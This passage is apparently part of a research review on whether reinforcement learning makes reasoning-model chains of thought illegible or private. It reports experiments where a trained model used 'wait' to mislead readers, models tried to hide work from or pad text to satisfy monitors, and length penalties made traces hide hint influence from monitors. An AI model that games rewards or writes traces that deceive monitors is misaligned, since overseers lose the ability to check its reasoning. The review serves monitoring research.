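The trained model learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then add bad reasoning that led to a wrong conclusion. It still gave the first answer, but the original model, reading the same text, gave the wrong conclusion as its answer. The trained model used "wait" to mark what came after it as false, whereas the word normally signals a problem with what came before.

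This is pragmatic drift without a second trained agent. A person reading the trace would be misled in the same way as the original model, with no grammatical clue that anything was wrong. The result establishes the narrow point that one model can develop a private reading of its own text. However, the training explicitly rewarded misleading another reader, which ordinary RLVR does not do.

The model did not readily develop hidden codes in the team's other experiments. The team gave it two questions at once and tried to get it to work on the second while it appeared to reason about the first. In one version, a monitor penalised any visible reference to the second question. In another, a penalty grew with the length of the model's second trace relative to the first. The model wrote empty text that satisfied the monitor, or padded the first trace to make the second relatively short, but it never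 hid useful work in the first trace.

### Whether other models can follow the trace

If a model's writing and reading have drifted together, the model should understand its own traces better than other models do. *There might be a canary for chain of thought illegibility*, an informal proposal, suggests testing this by giving two models each other's traces. Normally, the same trace should work better for both models. If each model instead does better with its own, the traces probably contain something that only their writers can use. Sullivan and Koller had separate runs read one another's traces, but did not compare this with how well each run read its own.

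*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reports a much larger test with outside readers. The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam. They then gave two small models the first part of a trace, from a few percent of its steps up to all of them, and let them finish the problem. They used only problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved. Their measure, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all these starting points.

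More accurate models tended to write traces that were less useful to the small models, with a rank correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate at 81%, ranked eleventh of the 12 for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first and third for transfer utility. Magistral-Small wrote the least useful traces, though it was only in the middle for accuracy. The abstract's claim that the best-performing models rank lowest therefore fits GPT-OSS better than it fits strong models in general.

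A trace in perfect English can also score low if it skips steps that a small model cannot fill in. Longer traces were considerably more useful, and GPT-OSS-120B writes fairly concisely. But the negative correlation hardly changed when the researchers controlled for length, so something else must explain the difference between the models.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test on some of the problems with stronger readers, including reasoning models and members of the writers' own families. All of them ranked the traces much as the small models did, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.93. If each family had a private code, its traces should have been unusually helpful to its own members, and the rankings should have disagreed. This is moderately good evidence against widespread private codes in these 12 models, though the test would miss a small advantage or a code that only the writer could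 read.

Transfer utility is also relevant to monitoring. The researchers inserted a mistake into each trace and asked small models, acting as monitors, whether the reasoning was correct. On mathematics, the monitors raised fewer false alarms for models with high transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.90 for one of the monitors. On the science questions, no such advantage remained after controlling for length. This may be because a small model can check a sum by following the steps but doesn't know enough chemistry to check a science answer.

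### Whether the text changes the answer

The second difference from the games is that a reasoning model has the question as well as its own trace, and can do some of its computation without writing it down. The trace might therefore have little effect on the answer. If so, the reward would not require the wording to mean anything, either to the model or to a human reader.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) discusses a similar problem with agents that have other information besides the message. A message can vary with what the speaker sees, which the paper calls positive signalling, while the listener ignores it. To show that the message affects the listener, which the paper calls positive listening, an experimenter has to change the message, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the listener acts differently. In a game about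 pencils and cups, the experimenter would swap "ba" for "du" and check whether the listener switches its choice.

There are equivalent tests for traces:

- Truncation cuts the trace short and asks for the answer at once. *MamaReason* (2026) describes this as a test of what the model would answer from part of its reasoning.
- Deletion takes out a piece and keeps the rest. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, remove one sentence at a time and check whether the answer changes.
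- Replacement puts other text in the same place. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced whole traces with strings of dots of various lengths.

Readable text can fail these tests. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that had to find the fastest of five runners. A measure taken from the model's internal activations put the probability of its final answer at 0.97 after the first step. The model then correctly worked out the runners' average speeds over ten more steps, and the probability never moved by more than 0.03. This suggests that the model did not rely on these later steps, but does not prove it, because the measure may reflect which answer token the model favours rather than whether it has solved the problem. Penalising unfaithful reasoning may not help, since *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*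 (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) found that a model can appear to comply without relying on what it writes.

The tests can also disagree. In the two-question experiment with the monitor, Baherwani and colleagues deleted the first trace, and accuracy on the second question fell from 96.5% to 94.4%. When they put a single random token in its place, accuracy recovered completely. The model needed something in that position, but it didn't matter what, so the deletion result alone would have wrongly suggested that the model was using the first trace. Deletion can also miss information that the model does use. If a trace states twice that the notebooks cost $12, removing either sentence changes nothing, even though the model uses the number.

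Replacing a trace with filler raises another difficulty, because a model may be able to compute while it processes the filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that transformers can match chain-of-thought performance with filler on certain tasks. Commercial models at the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately.

Some newer models are more accurate when filler text precedes the answer. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 newer models by inserting the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer and allowing no other reasoning. The numbers were the same for every problem, so they could not have contained any working. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either task, and for several other models the effect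 depended on the task.

It is less clear what the models did with the extra tokens. In one test on Qwen3-235B, the benefit persisted even when the model could not draw on the question while processing the filler, so it cannot have been using those tokens to work on the problem. The filler may just have changed how the model distributed its attention. In another test, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but write "N/A" if the product was odd. The filler, in which a monitor would have seen only a list of numbers, raised the model's success at spotting odd products from 33.5% to 44.5% without reducing its accuracy on the multiplications it did answer.

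These gains are small compared with what a real chain of thought provides, so filler cannot replace the trace on hard problems. But they show that a token can help a model regardless of its meaning. When a trace helps in this way, rewarding success does not push the model to keep one word over another. Wording should be most firmly tied to meaning on long problems, where the model has to use the trace as working memory.

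### Jose's tests of illegible traces

None of this shows whether the strange passages in real traces help the model reach its answer. Jose investigated this in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, using the hardest set of GPQA science questions with the multiple-choice options removed. The 14 models were DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B, six Claude models, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1. GPT-4o graded each trace in chunks, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read.

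Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, usually late in the trace. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero, almost never did. Harder questions produced more illegible text. The paper's abstract says that larger models tend to be less legible than smaller ones with the same kind of training, but Jose's summary describes legibility as mostly uncorrelated with size.

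To see whether QwQ used its illegible text, Jose cut its traces where they first became hard to read and made the model answer from the legible part. Accuracy fell by 53%, and Jose concluded that the illegible text was helping.

The test supports a weaker conclusion. Illegible text tends to come late, and cutting a trace at the first illegible passage also removes any readable reasoning after it, which can itself hurt performance. To isolate the effect of illegible text, one would have to cut fully readable traces at the same points and compare the drops in performance.

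Jose's other test avoids this problem. QwQ answered each question 100 times, and Jose compared the legibility of each trace with whether its answer was right. Illegible traces were right more often on some questions and less often on others, and the average correlation was close to zero (0.06). This suggests that QwQ had not discovered a language that was better for solving problems, since its least legible traces should then have been right more often. The illegible text could still do the same job as ordinary reasoning equally well.

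Nostalgebraist soon disputed the legibility scores, having found R1's traces easy to read in ordinary use, and suspected that the provider running the model for Jose had set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with a different provider, using Jose's code and the same 100 questions, with three answers to each.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Original provider (Targon) | New provider (Novita) |
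|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The figures for the original provider are nostalgebraist's calculations from Jose's data. Jose's paper reports 29.4% of traces in the most illegible group, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure. The new provider had no traces in that group, so it hardly matters which figure is used.

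R1 answered more accurately with the new provider, where it wrote no gibberish, which suggests that the gibberish had not been helping. The improvement was largest on the questions where the original traces had been least legible. Among questions with an average score of 7 or more, the original provider's answers were wrong 78% of the time, and the new provider's 48%. Both providers apparently ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision does not explain the difference.

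In a reply to nostalgebraist, Jose agreed that bad setups had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose added that the grader had inflated some scores for text that was legible but hard to follow. Others have had similar trouble. The post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model as the judge.

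Nostalgebraist repeated only the R1 experiment, not Jose's two tests of usefulness, which were both on QwQ. Jose suspects, but is not confident, that QwQ depends less on the provider than R1 does. Jose also argues that illegible text can help a model reach an answer even if legible text would have helped more. Nostalgebraist did not test this and agrees that it is possible, but doubts that it was true of R1's gibberish.

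The final responses in Jose's data were coherent, which fits poorly with a simple setup fault, because according to nostalgebraist a bad setup can garble the response as well as the trace. A fault might damage a long trace more than a short answer, but nobody has shown that this explains the coherent responses.

R1 should no longer count as an example of a model whose reasoning often turns into gibberish, which removes part of Schoen's evidence that drift is the default. Schoen's other examples do not depend on Jose's experiments. OpenAI observed the changing terms in o3, and DeepSeek reported R1-Zero's poor readability from its own training.

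### A working code, a leftover habit or noise

Jose offers three explanations of strange text, which the tests above help to distinguish. The text could be a code that carries information the model uses, a leftover habit that training reinforced because it happened to accompany success, or noise from unstable training or a faulty setup.

Replacing a working code with unrelated words should make the answers worse. The only clear example of such a code here is the reversed use of "wait", where a specific word determined which answer the trained model kept. In the older emergent-communication games, "punk" for "child" was also a working code, since the listener translated it into the right German word.

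If the text is a leftover habit, deleting it may still hurt performance, because the model learned to answer with some text there, but other text will work just as well. This fits the first trace in the two-question experiment, which a single random token could replace. The lists of colours and fruits also look like habits. The wording of such a habit can drift freely, since changing it doesn't hurt performance.

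Removing noise should do no harm and may help. The best example of such noise is R1's gibberish under the original provider, which is not evidence of what outcome rewards do to language.

The boundaries between these may shift during training. A comment on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, the project that produced nonsensical tokens at high temperatures, predicts that experiments will give seemingly contradictory results. In some the model will ignore its gibberish, in others it will use gibberish that plain text could replace, and in a few it will need the gibberish. All three could result from one process in which models gradually find uses for whatever text they happen to produce. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why a test on one model is weak evidence about another.

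QwQ's illegible text remains unclassified. The truncation result suggests that it has some function, but the repeated samples suggest that it has no advantage over ordinary language, so it seems more like a habit than a code. Frequency counts alone don't support even a tentative conclusion like this about "overshadow" and "illusions" in o3's traces. Outsiders would have to delete or replace the words and see whether the answers changed, but developers of closed models generally provide only summaries of the traces, as Roytburg and colleagues note.

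## Pressure to be short

Many developers penalize reasoning models for length, because every token takes time and money to generate. A common worry is that this penalty will push models into a compressed private language. The picture game and the translation game provide little evidence about this, because their speakers drifted away from English without any penalty for length. The closest experiments are signalling games in which agents invent a code from scratch and researchers vary the penalty for long messages.

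### Length in the signalling games

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents would obey Zipf's law of abbreviation, the tendency of common words in human languages to be short. A speaker saw one of 1,000 inputs and sent a message, which a listener used to identify the input. In the setting closest to human language, messages could contain up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40. The most common input appeared in 13% of rounds and the least common appeared a thousand times less often, a distribution similar to that of words in ordinary text.

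The agents' messages were nearly as long as allowed. Weighted by input frequency, they averaged 29.4 symbols, while the best possible code needs only 2.3. The most common inputs even got the longest messages, and much of a typical message was one symbol repeated. The listener seems to be the cause. Untrained speakers showed no bias toward long messages, but untrained listeners already responded more distinctly to the long messages of trained speakers than to shorter codes. Long messages were therefore easier to tell apart, and there was no pressure on the speaker to shorten them.

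When the researchers added a penalty of 0.5 per symbol to the loss, the average message length fell to 7.2 symbols, and the agents used the shorter messages for common inputs. But training became less reliable, and when the penalty was large enough, the agents never learned to communicate.

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, got much closer to human word lengths by changing both agents. The "lazy" speaker pays for length only once communication works. The "impatient" listener guesses after every symbol, and each guess counts towards the loss. For a message of $T$ symbols, with $\ell_k$ the loss on the guess after $k$ symbols, the agents minimise

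$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \ell_k + \alpha\,T, \qquad \alpha = \frac{(\text{accuracy})^{45}}{10}$$

The researchers also measured how many symbols the listener used by randomly replacing one symbol at a time and checking whether the listener's guess changed. With ordinary agents, only 11% of the symbols affected the guess, and these came at the end of the message. With the lazy speaker and impatient listener, 60% did, and these came at the beginning.

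| Code for 1,000 inputs | Average length, weighted by frequency | Symbols that affect the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 29.9 | 11% |
| Fixed charge on the speaker | 7.2 | not measured |
| Lazy speaker, impatient listener | 3.8 | 60% |
| English words (letters) | 3.7 | not applicable |
| Best possible code | 2.3 | 100% |

Rita and colleagues conclude that short codes require both a lazy speaker and an impatient listener, but this depends on how they set the length penalty. Their penalty shrinks as accuracy falls, and at 90% accuracy $\alpha$ is less than 1% of its full value. A lazy speaker with an ordinary listener kept sending long messages because the useful symbols were at the end, so any shortening hurt accuracy and almost removed the penalty. An impatient listener alone brought the average down only to about 20 symbols. The earlier study used a fixed penalty, which shortened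 messages a great deal even with an ordinary listener. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, also reports that human-like word lengths appeared only after researchers added a bias towards efficiency.

None of these agents started with a human language, so the games cannot show that a length penalty causes drift away from one. But without a length penalty, messages can fill up with symbols that the receiving agent ignores. Some of the filler in reasoning traces may also come from the lack of a length penalty.

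### What a token buys in a reasoning model

Most of the 30 symbols in the signalling game were waste. In a reasoning model, each extra token gives the network another pass and somewhere to store an intermediate result, so a shorter trace can also mean less computation. If a developer charges $\lambda$ per token, the reward for a response of $n$ tokens is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] - \lambda n$$

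Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.0001. A check of 500 tokens then reduces the reward by 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. If the model could write the same check in 100 tokens of shorthand, that threshold would fall to 1 point. The length penalty therefore creates an incentive to use shorthand, and the picture game had no such incentive.

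But a model can also save tokens by leaving out steps it doesn't need, or by doing more of the computation in its activations without writing it down. Neither requires words to change meaning. Chains of thought seem to contain plenty that can be left out. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, penalised long responses only on problems that the model had already mastered and had once solved more briefly. Responses became 20–40% shorter, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

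Developers can also shorten traces by design. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the predictable, recurring phrases that organise the reasoning from the content specific to the problem, and uses this difference to compress traces with "supertokens". If each supertoken stands for a fixed phrase, a simple program could turn the trace back into ordinary text for a monitor. That would not work for a shorthand that emerged during training, because it would not come with a list of what each term stands for.

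Omissions can make a chain of thought harder to monitor even when the remaining text is plain English. *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to write shorter traces and then giving them misleading hints. The models kept most of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The hints influenced their answers about as much as before, but the traces mentioned the hints less often, so a monitor was less likely to notice the influence. The traces became less monitorable without language drift, and a legibility score would not detect the change.

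The post *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports a milder result from training Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a length penalty for correct answers. Laziness and shortcuts became more common, and the model refused more requests involving fraud or deception, but the researchers found no critically bad side effects.

### Shorthand that saves no tokens

A length penalty can produce a private code only if the code takes fewer tokens than ordinary language. In the LessWrong discussion, 1a3orn checked this on traces from DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with both a length penalty and a reward for staying in one language. The test questions were puzzles about the order of several events, each named after an animal.

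The traces became terser as they went on. Early sentences were mostly complete, but later ones dropped verbs such as "is" and "are", and lists lost the spaces after their commas. In one trace the model also defined abbreviations for the animals. At first sight this looks like the beginning of a compressed language.

The abbreviations, however, did not reduce the token count. "Dog" is one token for this model, but "Dg" is two, and the same is true of "Fish" and "Fs". "Cat" and "Ct" are one token each. When 1a3orn wrote out the words of a 92-token shorthand passage in full, the count fell to 89. Because abbreviating saves letters but not tokens, the model probably learned the habit from people's notes.

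The occasional Chinese supports the same conclusion. Some of it made sense in context, such as the word for "at least" in the middle of an English sentence, and some contained the phonetic typing slips described earlier. Reproducing typing errors would not help a model invent an efficient code.

This is good evidence about the abbreviations, but it doesn't cover the whole style. 1a3orn restored the missing letters but not the missing words, and dropping a verb usually does save a token. The length penalty may well have made note-like writing more common, even if human notes supplied the pattern. The comparison also rests on one passage from one model. Still, people's notes often get terser towards the end, and a penalty that is the same for every token gives no obvious reason for a trace to do so.

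Others in the discussion accepted much of this analysis but questioned how reassuring it is. One pointed out that dense notes to oneself can diverge from an explanation written for others while remaining more or less English. Another thought this was the most likely way for traces to stop being usable as evidence of misbehaviour without the model trying to hide anything. A monitor may not be able to follow a style even if it has a human origin.

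1a3orn replies that models could write much more densely and still be writing English. Good essayists pack far more into a sentence than current models do in their traces, and people can still read them. This weakens the case that efficiency will force models out of English. But essayists revise until strangers can follow them, while a length penalty rewards a model for being brief whether or not anyone can follow the result.

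The abbreviations in the animal puzzle would cause a monitor little trouble, because the model defined them in the trace before using them. If shorthand became fixed over many training runs, the model would not need to define it, and a monitor would have to interpret it without a definition.

### Token budgets and guessing

The SPAR project *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* tried to produce compressed reasoning. The researchers hoped that a tight length budget would give them a model to study whose traces were illegible but useful. They used GRPO on mathematics problems to train two models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. A language model rated the readability of the resulting traces from 0 to 100.

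For the budget experiments they used the larger model. The prompt stated a budget $b$, and a response of $n$ tokens earned

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] - 0.002\,|b - n|$$

A correct answer that missed its budget by 500 tokens therefore earned no reward. The penalty also applied to responses that were too short, so it encouraged responses to match a target length more than to be short.

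In an early run, the researchers gave some problems a budget of 10 tokens and others a budget of 500. After 8,000 training examples, the model used about 270 tokens on the small-budget problems and got 86.5% right, compared with 88.8% on the large-budget ones. Its responses had become more concise but not cryptic. With the 500-token budget, it sometimes padded its response by inventing a second problem, in one case based on the budget instruction.

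After longer training under a tighter budget, about 30,000 examples at 50 tokens, the model had mostly stopped calculating and adjusted its text to reach exactly 50 tokens. One problem asks by how many metres runner A wins a 200-metre race if A takes 18 seconds and B takes 7 seconds longer. The correct answer is 56. The model writes that the speeds are known, states twice that the result is 14 metres, and stops.

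The researchers then removed the penalty for small misses and gradually lowered the budget from 300–500 tokens to at most 200. The model ended at about 180 tokens on average, but its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. People could generally read its reasoning, though it was not always coherent. The model also tended to write only a plan in the reasoning block and do the calculations in the response that followed, so a monitor that read only the block would have missed them.

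The project found no good example of a working code. This counts against the idea that any pressure to be short produces one, but the test was not very demanding. On long runs even the training reward sometimes fell, so the guessing was partly a failure of training and not the best available trade-off between length and accuracy. GRPO may have contributed. If all five responses to a question are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO magnifies any difference.

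The researchers acknowledge that larger models might also do better. In the alien game, only the stronger models could build a code, and they needed a separate channel to agree on it. A model with 7 billion parameters and no such channel may be unable to build a code.

In a comment on the project, one reader described how pressure to write longer traces produced gibberish. The reader was training Qwen3-4B to forecast events, and its traces kept getting shorter because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. A penalty for straying far from 1,000 tokens led to strange, rambling sentences, and a target near the original 1,600 led to complete gibberish. A looser target of around 600 left the traces normal. The reader has deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it resembles the signalling game, where agents filled the available space with symbols that carried no information.

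### Gibberish from temperature and from rewarded divergence

The same project found two more reliable ways to make traces strange, neither of which involved length. One was a high sampling temperature during training. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for unpredictable text, odd tokens became increasingly frequent while accuracy on school mathematics held steady or rose. At 1.3, or without the bonus, these tokens were rare or absent.

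In one example, Carrie wants an $800 phone, can trade in her old one for $240, and earns $80 a week. The trace is full of fragments of computer code and characters from several scripts. Between them, in plain English, the model subtracts 240 from 800, divides 560 by 80 and gets 7 weeks. In almost every case, the researchers found that the steps needed for the answer stayed readable, and the model seemed to have learned to ignore the rest.

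Some of the odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", turned up in several independent runs. A shared starting point explains this more naturally than random choice, which would seldom produce the same tokens in separate runs. However, the researchers did not test how likely the original model was to write these words.

The habit could also persist after the conditions that produced it had ended. The researchers trained the small model at a temperature of 1.5 on about 64,000 problems from a larger collection, this time without the bonus. It then wrote some nonsense even when they sampled from it at a temperature of 1, though it still answered correctly.

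The other method reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which rewarded the model for moving away from its starting point. The models often solved the problem in ordinary language and then added junk at the end. In one response, the model correctly adds up 8 hours of activities, but its reasoning about how to format the answer becomes confused, and it then repeats an exclamation mark and a dollar sign over and over.

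Adding junk after the solution was the easiest way to earn the extra reward, since it increased the divergence without disturbing the reasoning. When the researchers asked the model to explain its strange tokens, it could not. At a low temperature of 0.3, the traces often stayed fully readable despite the same kind of reward, presumably because the model rarely sampled anything odd enough for the reward to reinforce.

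These results indicate that a model can move far from human text, as measured by KL divergence, while everything it needs for the answer remains in English. The experiments differ from commercial training, however. Both models were small and had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the researchers updated only a small set of added weights. Developers do not normally reward divergence, and the high temperature garbled the final responses as well as the traces. The researchers judged the gibberish useless mainly by reading it. As a stricter test, they suggest training one copy of a model on the original traces and another on the traces with the gibberish removed, then comparing the two.

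### Compressed text that models can still read

Models can use a compressed code when prompted to, even though training failed to produce one. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompted models to compress a document for another model, with no concern for human readers, and to mix languages, symbols and emojis wherever that saved space. They call the output BabelTele. In their headline result, it kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length.

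BabelTele text is far from ordinary English. Its perplexity under eight language models was 14 to 22 times that of the original documents, while plain summaries scored close to the originals. On questions about ten long passages, university students did worse with BabelTele than with the original text, but Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate.

If BabelTele were a private code, each model should be the best reader of its own text. In a test of this, six models answered 214 questions using their own and one another's compressed passages. Kimi scored 93.0% with the original passages but 68.7% with its own compressed versions, lower than the other five models, which scored between 69.6% and 77.1% on the same versions. GPT-5.4 compressed less aggressively, and every model scored at least 89% on its text. Poor results therefore seem to come from lost information rather than a private code.

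The compressed text also took more reasoning to read. DeepSeek's model used an average of 473 reasoning tokens per question with the original passages, 628 with Claude's compressions and 2,493 with Kimi's. Readers also needed extra reasoning for heavily shortened summaries, so the effect is not specific to BabelTele. It still matters for reasoning traces, because a short trace helps a model little if the model then uses the tokens it saved to decode it.

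Zhu and colleagues show that current models can already write and read dense text that people struggle with. This supports the claim that such drift is possible, since a model would not have to learn the skill during reinforcement learning. But these models had explicit instructions to abandon readability, and they were compressing existing documents. A reasoning model has to find the answer as it writes, and if it writes fewer tokens, it loses the computation that the missing tokens would have provided.

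A human could not follow a trace in this style, but an automated monitor perhaps could, since models from other developers were able to read the style without any training. Shorthand that acquired its meanings during reinforcement learning might be harder for a monitor to read, because its symbols need not resemble anything in the monitor's training data.

### Short messages that people can follow

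A penalty for length can also make language clearer. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained models on a picture game in which the same four images recur. Without such training, models tend to keep their long descriptions where people would settle on short names. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that asking models to communicate efficiently barely changed the length of their messages.

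The speaker was a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. It produced four descriptions of each picture, and a second model guessed which picture each description meant. The speaker was then trained to prefer the shortest successful description over longer or unsuccessful ones. Only the speaker was trained, so the two models could not drift together.

The researchers then had people play as listeners. Over a game with photographs, the speaker's messages became 41% shorter and the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, abstract figures that have no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth appearance of a photograph, people responded 52% faster than they did to a model that didn't adapt. The speaker mostly dropped small words and kept the nouns, verbs and adjectives, as people do.

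The training signal had to reward both success and brevity. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded success alone, messages grew 7% longer over the game. When they rewarded brevity alone, a simulated listener did little better than chance. The tight budget in the SPAR project had much the same effect as rewarding brevity alone, although the project still rewarded correct answers.

This study is the best evidence that pressure to be short need not produce a private language, even when training creates new conventions. The comparison with reasoning traces is limited in an important way, though, because the speaker's messages had to work for a separate listener that already understood ordinary descriptions, whereas a reasoning model under a length penalty only has to produce text that it can use itself. The human listeners had also followed each game from its first round, so the researchers did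 not test whether a newcomer who saw only the last, shortest messages could understand them.

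## Remedies that hold the writer to human language

Besides relying on a listener to keep messages readable, a developer can constrain the writer directly, by penalising unusual text or continuing to train it on ordinary text. Researchers tried several such methods on the speakers in emergent-communication games, and most reduced drift. A developer could apply all of them to a reasoning model, but whether they would work as well depends on why they worked in the games.

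### A penalty for leaving the pretrained model

The most direct method is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of divergence. After the model writes a response, the reference calculates how likely it would have been to write the same text. The less likely it was, the larger the penalty.

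A standard result gives the model that maximises this objective:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so they keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model. If the reference model writes a clear solution 10,000 times as often as a garbled one with the same answer, the best model under the penalty will too. An outcome reward doesn't distinguish between correct responses, so the penalty determines how often the model writes each one. This argument doesn't depend on a listener, so it applies to a reasoning model as much as to a speaker.

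In the picture game, however, the penalty restored most of the speaker's grammar, but its messages were still harder for people to use than the captioning model's.

One reason is that the penalty is larger for broken grammar than for a shifted meaning. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the captioning model would write "ground" with a probability of 30%, "tree" with 3%, and a second "camping" with 1 in 20,000. The penalty for a speaker that always writes "ground" there is 1.2 nats, compared with 3.5 for "tree" and 9.9 for "camping". Reserving "Mike has a hat" for yellow hats adds very little penalty, because the sentence is an ordinary caption for any picture of Mike in a hat. The language-model constraint in the translation game had a similar weakness, since it rewarded fluent English regardless of its meaning.

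For a reasoning model, the penalty covers both the trace and the answer. If the trace has a private meaning, the reference model may interpret it differently and assign the trained model's answer a low probability, which adds to the penalty. In principle, the reference model then acts somewhat like a frozen listener. But it also has the question, so it may predict the answer without decoding the trace.

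The protection also depends on the penalty's weight, $\beta$. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a $\beta$ of 0.001 for training R1-Zero. With the penalty as the paper writes it, a reward of 1 for a correct answer offsets 1,000 nats of divergence. If the reference would have given the trained model's answer only 1% of the time after reading the trace, the penalty is 4.6 nats, which lowers the reward by less than 0.005. A hundred tokens as improbable as the second "camping" would still raise the net reward if they turned a wrong answer into a right one. Useless filler would bring no such gain, but the penalty against it would be weak compared with the chance fluctuations in training.

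DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps during a run of 10,400 steps. A moving reference slows drift but doesn't limit how far it can go. If an odd word became twice as likely in each 400-step period, the penalty would never reflect more than one doubling, or 0.69 nats per use, even though after ten periods the word would be about 1,000 times as likely as at the start.

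Developers have practical reasons to keep the penalty this light. DeepSeek-AI expected the model to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and wanted to leave it room to explore while keeping training stable. The penalty can also discourage long reasoning in PPO, the older algorithm, which subtracts it at every token, so the total adds up over a long response. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. With either algorithm, computing the penalty requires running a second large model on every response. Some researchers leave the penalty out, as Shenfeld and colleagues did in experiments, and their models still stayed fairly close to their starting points.

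A KL penalty should therefore still protect the form of a trace, provided that the reference model stays fixed and the coefficient is large enough to have an effect. DeepSeek-AI met neither condition. It is uncertain how much a stricter penalty would reduce accuracy. Sullivan and Koller prove that any finite limit on drift sacrifices some reward, but their theorem does not estimate the loss in accuracy.

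### Human examples during reward training

Another option is to keep teaching the writer English while it trains on reward. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, call this supervised self-play. The agents play the game for reward and also imitate human examples, either in alternating rounds or in some other mixture. One can write the combined loss as

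$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{game}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on imitation.

In one of their games, a speaker described a photograph and a listener had to find it among ten. The researchers wanted a listener that could understand English, so they measured how well it did with human captions. Most rounds of the game lowered this score, but it recovered in the next round of imitation, and over many rounds it rose. Agents that did all their imitation first and then only played the game ended up much worse than agents that alternated between the two. Freezing the speaker during play helped slightly, which Lowe and colleagues attribute to less drift.

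The order of imitation and play also mattered. In a very simple game with ten words, the researchers used a program to generate the target language and gave the agents examples for only some of the words. When imitation came first, the agents later worked out sensible uses for the remaining words through play. When play came first, imitation corrected only the words in the examples. Some corrections clashed with the agents' own words, and the resulting language no longer solved the task. Examples of a target language may therefore be better at preserving it than at repairing a language that has already drifted.

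The agents in both games had no pretraining on large collections of text, and their examples came from the same kind of task as the game. The translation game is a harder test because the examples come from TED talks while the game uses picture captions. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that supervised self-play preserved the speaker's English for about 150,000 steps, after which the English score collapsed. Giving imitation more weight delayed the collapse but reduced success at the task.

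Lu and colleagues compared the directions in which the two losses pushed the speaker's weights. At first the directions were unrelated, so reducing one loss barely raised the other. They began to oppose each other at about the time of the collapse. The researchers hypothesize that the mismatch between talks and captions is the cause.

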